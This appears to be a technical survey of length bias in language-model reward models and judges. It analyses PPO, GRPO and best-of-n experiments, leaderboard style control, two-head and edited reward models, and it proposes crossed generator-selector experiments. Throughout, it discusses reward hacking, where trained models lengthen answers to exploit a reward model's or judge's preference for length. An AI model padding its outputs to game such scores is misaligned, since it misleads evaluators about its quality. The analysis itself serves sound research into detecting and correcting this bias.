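Singhal and colleagues used a panel of prompted OpenAI models as judges, which might also have favored long answers. In one check, the panel compared the longest of eight answers from the SFT model with an ordinary answer from the same model. The longest answer won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 52% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, and only the Stack result differed significantly from 50%. On WebGPT, the longest answers averaged 141 tokens, 41 more than the ordinary ones, and had no advantage, whereas the PPO model won 58% of comparisons with the same SFT model. Length alone therefore can't explain the panel's preference for PPO on WebGPT, unless length starts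 to matter only well above 141 tokens.

Researchers also use length control to rule out length as an explanation for other biases. *Play Favorites* (2025) studies judges that give higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. Adding Dubois and colleagues' length term to its regression left the estimates of this self-bias virtually unchanged, although the judges' scores rose with length.

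### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a user answers from two anonymous models and asks for a vote. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds terms to the regression for differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

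The length term uses the relative difference, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B). Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ much more (0.33) than answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any formatting feature. An answer one standard deviation longer in relative terms thus had about 28% higher odds of winning. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *WorldPM* (2025) also found that length mattered more than formatting when it applied style control to tests of preference models.

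Leaderboards have since adopted such adjustments, but they differ in what they adjust for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began adjusting a new type of vote for bias towards the model on the left and towards models from the organisation that had supplied the earlier turns of the conversation.

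The most detailed criticism is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French government leaderboard Compar:IA. In its full regression, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. This is not comparable with the 28% above, because the paper standardises the raw difference in tokens. The estimated effect of length also depends on which other features the regression includes. The length coefficient was much larger before the paper added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length.

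Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment moved 36 models by ten places or more, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much the adjustment matters.

### From a vanished gain to a cause

Suppose that PPO raises a model's reward and that the gain vanishes at equal length. A developer concludes that the reward model prefers long answers and therefore made the answers longer. The conclusion needs four premises:

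1. The comparison at equal length is sound, so the gain did pass through length.
2. The scores in the comparison come from the reward model under suspicion.
3. Longer answers score higher because they are longer.
4. Those higher scores are what made the system's answers longer.

Sparse buckets and mixed prompts already raise doubts about whether the comparison is sound. What it shows also depends on whose scores it uses. Singhal and colleagues used the same reward model for training and for the comparison, so their result does concern that reward model. In length-controlled AlpacaEval the scores come from a judge, and on Arena they come from voters. If a model's advantage there disappears at equal length, the finding is about the judge or the voters, and the reward model that trained the system may have had different preferences.

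If longer answers also tend to contain something valuable, such as worked examples, their higher scores don't show that the reward model prefers length. The stratified test can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for worked examples. In the two-bucket example, the ratio is 19% either way.

A reward model that favors long answers may not have caused answers to grow longer. When GPT-4 Turbo was prompted to answer with as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose by 14.3 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.6. Nearly all of the gain came from length, yet the prompt had made the answers longer, and no reward model had chosen between them. Similarly, the division by length in GRPO's loss could lengthen a generator's answers before a reward model that favors long answers scored them. The stratified test would then show a small non-length gain, and could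 not distinguish this case from one in which the reward model caused the growth.

The March 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard lists Samba-CoE-v0.2 both with and without best-of-16 sampling, and comparing these two entries comes closer to a test of selection.

| | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without best-of-16 | 1,469 | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| With best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% |

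If both entries used the same generator with the same settings, the selector added 109 characters. This follows from the lengths alone. The gain in win rate was 5.2 points before adjusting for length and 3.9 after, so about three-quarters of the improvement the judge measured was not due to length.

### When adjusting for length removes quality

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of model affects the judge's preference. Setting ΔL to zero is meant to block that path and leave the model's direct effect. This works only if nothing else influences both the length of an answer and the preference for it. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression that includes length but not reasoning attributes some of the reasoning's value to length, and the adjustment then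 subtracts that value. Zilinskas and colleagues make the same objection, that controlling for length "can therefore remove useful quality signal".

The error can also favour bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rightly scored the fragments poorly, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the fragments were both short and bad, a simple version of the regression attributed their losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

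A simpler length control averages the win rate over cases where the model's answer is longer and cases where it is shorter. It did much worse, as the same manipulation raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with the penalty. The average becomes unstable when one of the two groups contains few answers.

The adjusted win rate is still useful to a developer who wants to know how a model would do under a length budget, or for readers who have little time and may not want the extra reasoning. But it compares models at equal lengths, so a fall after adjustment is not evidence that the extra length was padding. Lamparth and colleagues make the general statistical point that subtracting a feature's fitted contribution from a reward removes an association, which for length can reflect several mechanisms at once.

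### Typical answers against unusual ones

Matching answers on length can mislead even when the reward model ignores length. Suppose an answer has 100 words, plus 100 if it contains a worked example and 100 if it contains padding. The reward model gives one point for a worked example and nothing for padding. The SFT model includes a worked example in 20% of its answers and, independently, padding in 20%. After training, the model includes a worked example in 50% of its answers and padding in all of them, perhaps because of how the loss treats length.

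| Length | SFT answers with a worked example | Trained model's answers with a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0% | no answers |
| 200 words | 50% | 0% |
| 300 words | 100% | 100% |
| All answers | 20% | 50% |

The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5, entirely because of the worked examples. But at equal length the trained model never does better, and at 200 words it does much worse. The stratified test would give a negative non-length gain, which would suggest that length accounts for more than the whole improvement.

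This happens because the two models write different kinds of 200-word answers. Such an answer is unusually long for the SFT model, and half the time the extra words are a worked example. It is the shortest answer the trained model gives, and the extra words are only padding. The same can happen with real models when their answer lengths barely overlap. If the SFT model's answers on WebGPT had a standard deviation of 29 tokens, as estimated earlier, a 160-token answer would be longer than about 98% of them. The PPO model's average was well above 160 tokens.

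### Matching within one candidate pool

A length-matched comparison gives evidence about the source of long answers if it keeps the generator fixed. The researcher compares the answers that the reward model selects with randomly chosen answers of the same length, to the same prompts, from the same generator. The two groups then differ only in how they were selected.

The random answers should come from the whole pool or, better, from a fresh sample. The rejected candidates alone are unsuitable because the reward model has already removed the best answers. A fresh sample can also be large enough to include a match for an unusually long selected answer.

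For any feature C of an answer, such as the presence of a worked example, the covariance identity gives the expected difference at length ℓ:

mean of C among selected answers − mean of C among random answers = Cov(C, w | L = ℓ) / E[w | L = ℓ],

where w is the selection weight. If the weight depends only on length, it is constant among answers of length ℓ, so the covariance and the difference are zero. A difference above zero means that the reward model picks out worked examples, or something that accompanies them, among answers of equal length.

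The SFT model in the last example writes answers that average 140 words. With n = 2, a selector that prefers answers with a worked example and ignores padding raises the average to 156 words, and one that prefers longer answers raises it to 167. (Both break ties at random.) Comparing answers of equal length distinguishes the two selectors. Of the model's 200-word answers, 50% contain a worked example. Among the 200-word answers that the selectors return, the share is 69% for the one that prefers worked examples and still 50% for the one that prefers length.

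The difference in mean length between selected and random answers, 16 or 27 words here, is how much length the selector adds. The matched comparison shows whether the selector also responds to content among answers of the same length. Even if it does, it may still prefer longer answers.

This comparison fails when length and content always vary together. If every 300-word answer contains a worked example and no 100-word answer does, selected and random answers of equal length will be alike whether the reward model prefers length or worked examples. The researcher then has to create answers the generator doesn't produce, such as padded ones without a worked example, or change what the reward model rewards and see whether the chosen answers become shorter.

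## Reward models that penalise or ignore length

A researcher who suspects that a reward model makes answers long can change how it treats length, keep the generator and prompts the same, and check whether the chosen answers become shorter. This is the most direct test of the reward model's role, but it isolates the effect of that change only if the old and new reward models are otherwise identical.

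Let R be the original reward model, and let R₀ be a version that ignores length but scores everything else as R does. The selector effect for generator G then has two parts:

M(G, R) − M(G, random) = [M(G, R) − M(G, R₀)] + [M(G, R₀) − M(G, random)].

The first bracket is the length that answers gain because R rewards length itself, and the second is the length they gain because R rewards content that tends to appear in longer answers. In the first section, two systems returned answers averaging 250 words from a generator averaging 200, and we could not distinguish them by their outputs. Replacing R with R₀ distinguishes them. If R scores answers only by length, R₀ scores them all equally, so the selection is random and the average falls to 200 words. If R selects answers with a worked example, R₀ is the same as R and the average stays at 250.

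### Subtracting a fixed amount per word

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty from each score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · L(y),

where L(y) is the answer's length and α the penalty per word or token. The covariance between length and the new score, among answers to one prompt, is Cov(L, r) − α · Var(L). It is zero when α equals ρσ_r/σ, the slope of the best straight-line fit of reward to length.

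Take generator A from the earlier example, whose answers have a standard deviation of 50 words, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.4. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the normal approximation gives these results for best-of-16:

| Penalty per 100 words | Correlation of new score with length | Change in mean length |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | +35 words |
| 0.4 points | 0.21 | +19 words |
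| 0.8 points | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 points | −0.40 | −35 words |

A length penalty controls length well, but it reveals little about why the answers were long. Suppose a generator writes 100-word and 300-word answers equally often, and only the 300-word answers contain a worked example, for which the reward model gives one point. A penalty of half a point per 100 words makes the two kinds of answer score the same. Best-of-2 then picks at random, and the average length of the chosen answers falls from 250 to 200 words, even though the reward model had no preference for length.

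A length penalty can shorten answers even when the reward model has no preferences and all of the length comes from the generator. In the third system of the first section, the generator wrote 300 words three times out of four and the selector picked at random. Any penalty makes the selector take the shorter of two answers, which lowers the average from 250 words to about 213.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also note in *ODIN* that the penalty needed to remove the correlation between reward and length depends on their covariance, which changes during training as the generator's answers change. They therefore treated the penalty, α, as a constant and tuned it by trial. Their preprint lists values from 0.000001 to 0.001 points per token, so even the largest penalty took only 0.1 points off an answer for 100 extra tokens.

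### Four changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to stop PPO from lengthening answers, three of which changed the reward model. The other four kept the reward model and changed how PPO used it:

- They made the KL penalty three times as strong.
- They scaled the rewards, subtracting a running mean from each score and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They left out answers more than 24 tokens above a typical starting length, replacing them with random answers from the same batch.
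- They added (1 − L/N) · s to each score, where s is a running standard deviation of the rewards and N is close to the starting model's mean length. This is a length penalty of s/N per token.

The table gives mean lengths in tokens. "Failed" marks runs in which the reward did not rise during training.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
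| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Scaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long answers left out | 127 | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |

On WebGPT, the three successful changes prevented most of the growth in length, but answers were still 20 to 28 tokens longer than the starting model's. The models trained with these changes also gained only about half as much reward as standard PPO. The simulated judges' preferences were less affected. They chose these models' answers over standard PPO's in 45% to 49% of comparisons, and the starting model's answers over standard PPO's in 42%.

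Two of these changes mainly alter the selection pressure. A stronger KL penalty weakens it directly, and the smaller rise in reward suggests that scaling the rewards weakened it too. Neither change affects which of two answers the reward model scores higher, so if longer answers scored higher before, outputs should still get somewhat longer during training.

Only the length penalty changes that preference, and it trained successfully only on RLCD. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty should have been enough to cancel the preference there. The gap between the starting model's average length and its longest-of-8 average implies a standard deviation of about 41 tokens. With a correlation of 0.67 between length and reward, reward rises by about 0.016 standard deviations per token. The penalty was 0.02 per token, yet answers grew from 59 to 72 tokens. Either the straight-line approximation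 is poor for these short answers, or something besides a simple preference for length added the 13 tokens.

### Three changes to the reward model

The other three changes retrained the reward model on different data. Balancing made longer and shorter answers win equally often. Random pairing added 25% more pairs, in which a rejected answer to the prompt counts as better than an answer to a different prompt. The third method kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the original data, to remove the easy length-biased pairs described earlier.

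The table shows each reward model's within-prompt correlation with length and its agreement with the labels, followed by the results of PPO. The last column is the win rate against standard PPO.

| Dataset and reward model | Correlation | Agreement | Mean length (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard | 0.72 | 61.5% | 230 | – |
| WebGPT, balanced | −0.13 | 52.6% | failed | – |
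| WebGPT, random pairs | 0.35 | 62.5% | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, low confidence | 0.67 | 58.8% | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, standard | 0.55 | 70.0% | 257 | – |
| Stack, balanced | −0.09 | 61.9% | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairs | 0.37 | 72.6% | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, low confidence | 0.31 | 59.5% | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD, standard | 0.67 | 80.0% | 94 | – |
| RLCD, balanced | 0.62 | 73.1% | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairs | 0.43 | 80.0% | 112 | 44% |
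| RLCD, low confidence | 0.57 | 77.2% | 97 | 50% |

Training with the balanced reward model for Stack produced the only answers shorter than the starting model's, averaging 148 tokens against 203. These answers won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO's much longer answers, so the extra length was not necessary for a high win rate.

### Are reward models the dominant source?

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the dominant source of the length biases they studied. They point out that answers kept growing under every change to PPO that trained successfully, and that the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The successful run on Stack showed that different preference data could stop the growth.

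"A Long Way to Go" replaced the reward model in PPO with a score based only on length, 1 − |L/T − 1|, which is highest when the answer's length L equals a target of T tokens. Mean length rose from 100 to 118 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 252 on Stack and from 59 to 98 on RLCD. The resulting models won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons with the starting model, close to standard PPO's 58%, 58% and 63%. A preference for length can therefore lengthen answers and reproduce most of PPO's measured improvement. This doesn't prove that the learned reward models worked the same way, especially on WebGPT, where standard PPO's answers were almost twice as long as those trained on the length score.

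The strongest evidence for their conclusion is the comparison on Stack. Both runs started from the same model and used PPO, but replacing the reward model reduced the final mean length from 257 tokens to 148. The difference might have been larger without the 256-token limit on answers. Whether PPO lengthens answers therefore depends on the reward, which agrees with the earlier finding that training with a reward model for harmlessness did not make answers longer.

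However, the comparison doesn't isolate the preference for length. Balancing the data also removed training pairs, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 70% to 61.9%. Its correlation with length was only −0.09. By the normal approximation, that would shorten answers by about 5 tokens under best-of-16. PPO can optimise harder than best-of-16, but a drop of 55 tokens suggests that the new reward model also rewarded something more common in shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may have other easily learned features. Replacing the reward model changed the length by 109 tokens, about twice the 54 that standard PPO had added, so this change can't measure how much the original preference contributed.

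The results on RLCD fit their conclusion less well. Random pairing reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but answers grew to 112 tokens instead of 94. On WebGPT, removing the confident examples barely changed the correlation, yet the final length fell from 230 to 141. One possible reason is that training also depends on the spread of the scores, which retraining can change. Another is that the correlation can change as the generator does.

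Ruling out PPO as a cause of longer outputs would require changing the parts of the algorithm that might add length. Many PPO implementations divide the loss by answer length, and none of the four changes removed that division. Length growth that remains under a stronger KL penalty or scaled rewards could therefore still come partly from it.

The failed runs also weaken the argument. Five of the 21 runs failed to raise the reward, including the one with the balanced reward model on WebGPT, the dataset where standard PPO added the most length. If longer answers are the main way to raise the reward, an intervention that completely stops answers from getting longer will also stop the reward from rising. Such a run counts as a failure and its length does not appear in the results, so the successful runs will tend to be those in which answers could still get longer.

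Singhal and colleagues take the failures of the length penalty and of omitting long answers as evidence that length plays a major role in PPO. That is plausible, but a reward too noisy to learn from would produce the same failures. The balanced WebGPT reward model agreed with only 52.6% of the labels, barely better than chance, so the generator may have learned little from it.

The experiments show that the choice of reward model can determine whether PPO lengthens or shortens answers. They do not establish how much of the growth came from the reward models' preference for length, and on WebGPT the run that would have tested this most directly failed.

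### Two reward heads

Removing training pairs discards information about quality along with the bias. Chen and colleagues instead keep all the pairs and give the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Both are linear functions of the same hidden state. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

1. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores, r_Q + r_L.
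2. The length loss is |corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L). It is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
3. The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of w_Q · w_L, the product of the two heads' weight vectors. It encourages the heads to use different directions in the hidden state.

After training, the length head is discarded and only r_Q is used as the reward. The length head is useful during training because people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. A single head that had to ignore length would have difficulty fitting such labels, but the length head can account for the part of them that depends on length.

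The reward models were trained on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The last two columns give accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
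| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, all three losses | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one point. But much of the preference for longer answers remained. When the last two columns are weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs, the one-head model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and the full two-head model in about 73%. People preferred the longer answer in 66%.

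The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compute the correlation over a batch of training examples, which mixes answers to different prompts. They apply the length loss to the preferred and rejected answers separately, so the loss rarely compares the two answers in a pair. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model can reduce the length loss by lowering all its scores for prompts with long answers, without changing which answer scores higher for any prompt. Judging by the numbers, it seems to have done this to some extent, and that part of the change would not affect best-of-n.

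To test the reward model in training, they started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens. They used PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's score with the score of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. For each method they trained models with many different settings, then compared the best GPT-4 win scores at each answer length. At 210 tokens and above, models trained with the two-head reward model always did better than those trained with the ordinary one, even when the ordinary one was combined with length penalties, limits on the reward and more tuning. When eight college students compared models with similar answer lengths, they also preferred the answers from models trained with the two-head reward model.

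These comparisons show better answers at a given length, but they don't measure how much shorter the answers become when only the reward model changes. Chen and colleagues selected models from runs with different settings to match answer lengths. Their best models trained with the quality head include some whose answers average 230, 245 and 260 tokens. Training with this head can still produce longer answers than the starting model's.

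### Two reward models and the same candidates

Best-of-n allows a cleaner comparison because the generator doesn't change. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a finished reward model and had the original and edited versions choose from the same candidate pools. Any difference in the length of the chosen answers must come from the edit.

Their method changes only w, the weights with which the reward model's last step turns the hidden state h into a score. They first train a separate small network to measure seven attributes of an answer from its hidden state. These are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute they find the direction C in the hidden states that varies with it, and change the weights to

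w_new = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C.

On the answers used to find C, an edit of strength λ multiplies the covariance between the score and the measured attribute by 1 − λ, so the covariance is zero at λ = 1 and changes sign above that. The edit resembles the linear probe correction described earlier, but its strength is adjustable. For each attribute, λ is set to the value between 0 and 2 that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

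For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four.

Liu, Miao and colleagues ran the best-of-n test with a reward model based on Mistral-7B and candidate answers from two generators, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the mean length, in words, of the chosen answers.

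| Generator | Reward model | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 246 | 253 | 265 |
| Qwen3-4B | One edit | 226 | 227 | 238 |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined edits | 221 | 220 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 263 | 263 | 267 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One edit | 232 | 225 | 232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Combined edits | 225 | 218 | 225 |

The combined edits shortened the chosen answers by 25 to 37 words for Qwen and 38 to 45 for Llama. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and gave the edited reward model's choices slightly higher average scores in all six comparisons, so the shorter answers showed no visible loss of quality.

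The edits also reduced the share of chosen answers that Claude judged unnecessarily verbose, from 65% to 55% for Qwen and from 70% to 57% for Llama at n = 16. More than half were still judged verbose, which suggests that unnecessary length was common among the candidates.

### The same exchange in training

Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained both generators with GRPO, once with the original reward model and once with the combined edits. Both runs for each generator used the same starting model, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds of training, they measured the answers to 100 held-out prompts.

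| Generator | Reward model | Mean length (words) | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined edits | 285 | 4.53 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Combined edits | 291 | 4.01 | 55% |

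Here the starting length is known. The original reward model added 57 words to Qwen's answers and the edited one added 11, so the edits removed about 81% of the growth. For Llama, the original added 17 words, and the edited version left the answers 10 words shorter than before training.

The smaller differences could be due to chance. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 150 words and the lengths of the two models' answers to the same prompt are uncorrelated. With 100 prompts, the difference between two means then has a standard error of about 21 words. The 46-word difference for Qwen would be more than twice that, but Llama's 27-word difference and the 11 words of growth that remained for Qwen would not. Retraining with different random seeds would add further variation.

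Despite that uncertainty, the Qwen runs are strong evidence that changing only the reward model can prevent much of the growth in length during training. Both runs used the same algorithm, so they also suggest that GRPO's loss added little length by itself in this setting, though the algorithm could still have amplified the original reward model's preferences.

### What the edit changes besides length

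The combined edits can also change how the reward model scores attributes such as confidence, formatting and sycophancy, so the edited model only approximates the R₀ of the ideal test. One edit alone produced 73% to 84% of the reduction in length, so most of the effect came from a single attribute. That attribute may not be length, since an edit against verbosity or formatting could also favour shorter answers.

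The edit may also overcorrect, making the reward model penalise length instead of ignoring it. On 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other, the original Mistral reward model agreed with them 20.3% of the time. A single edit raised agreement by 7 percentage points with λ = 0.5, by 22 with λ = 1, and by 31 with the strength chosen by the method. The chosen strength was therefore probably above 1, where the edited score falls as the measured attribute rises. A selector that always took the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so a gain can come from penalising length as well as from ignoring it.

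Liu, Miao and colleagues also estimate each direction C from answers to many different prompts, so a length preference could remain among answers to the same prompt, as with the two-head model. The lengths of the chosen answers show that the edit affects which answer is chosen for a given prompt, but not whether the choice becomes neutral to length.

Finally, they used only one of their five reward models in the best-of-n and training experiments. That model originally agreed with people least often on the 1,000 pairs, while InternLM2-7B already agreed 50.7% of the time. A reward model that favours length less would probably show a smaller reduction after editing.

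### The missing average

To calculate what share of the selector effect an edit removes, we also need M(G, random), the average length of all the candidates. Liu, Miao and colleagues give the length of the chosen answers but not this average. The table shows how much the share depends on this average, using the chosen answers' lengths of 246 and 221 words for Qwen at n = 16.

| Assumed average of all candidates | Original reward model adds | Edited reward model adds | Share of the increase removed |
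|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 46 words | 21 words | 54% |
| 221 words | 25 words | 0 words | 100% |
| 240 words | 6 words | −19 words | 417% |
| 274 words | −28 words | −53 words | no increase to remove |

The last row uses the average length of Qwen's answers before GRPO. If the best-of-n candidates had the same average, even the original reward model would have chosen shorter answers than random selection would have. But the two experiments may have used different prompts or sampling settings, so we can't assume the averages were the same.

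We could try to estimate the missing average from the normal approximation, in which mean length rises in proportion to m(n). Extending the line through n = 16 and n = 256 back to random choice should give the same average for the original and edited reward models, because the candidates are the same. For Qwen, it gives about 214 words with the original reward model and 209 with the combined edits, which agree fairly well. For Llama, it gives 256 and 225, which can't both be right, so the approximation isn't reliable enough to replace a direct measurement.

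### Crossing generators with selectors

A full experiment would combine several generators with several selectors and measure every combination, including random choice. It could use the following steps:

1. Choose one set of prompts and a token limit high enough that few answers reach it.
2. Sample the same large number of answers to each prompt from every generator, and save them all.
3. Score all the answers with every reward model.
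4. For each generator, reward model and value of n, calculate the mean length of the chosen answers. For random choice, calculate the mean length of all the answers.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random samples of the prompts.

The fourth step can be computed exactly without drawing groups of n. If a prompt has N saved answers with no tied scores, the answer ranked k-th from the bottom is the best of a random group of n with probability C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Multiplying each answer's length by this probability and adding the results gives the average length of the best answer over all possible groups.

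The generators should differ in how much their answers vary in length and in what the longer answers contain. The selectors should include the original reward model and at least two versions meant to be length-neutral, such as one trained on balanced data and one that has been edited. Each of these versions also changes something other than the preference for length, so the result would be more convincing if they agreed. The researcher should check how their scores correlate with length within each prompt, and how accurate they are on pairs of equally long answers.

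The next table adds an invented length-neutral column to the earlier example of generators A and B, with mean lengths in words.

| | Random choice | Length-neutral reward model | Original reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 200 | 210 | 235 |
| Generator B | 260 | 300 | 331 |

The reward model adds 35 words with generator A, 25 from its preference for length and 10 from its other preferences. It adds 71 words with generator B, but only 31 come from the preference for length, because B's better answers also tend to be longer. The preference for length therefore accounts for 71% of the selector effect with A and 44% with B, a difference that an experiment with only one generator could not show.

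A version for training would take more compute, because each combination needs its own training runs with several random seeds. It should also vary the algorithm, for example by dividing the loss by answer length in some runs and by a constant in others. The researcher should also report answer lengths from failed runs, so that the results aren't limited to runs in which the reward could rise.

Liu, Miao and colleagues have already scored best-of-n candidates from two generators with three versions of a reward model. Adding the column for random choice would require only the average length of those candidates.
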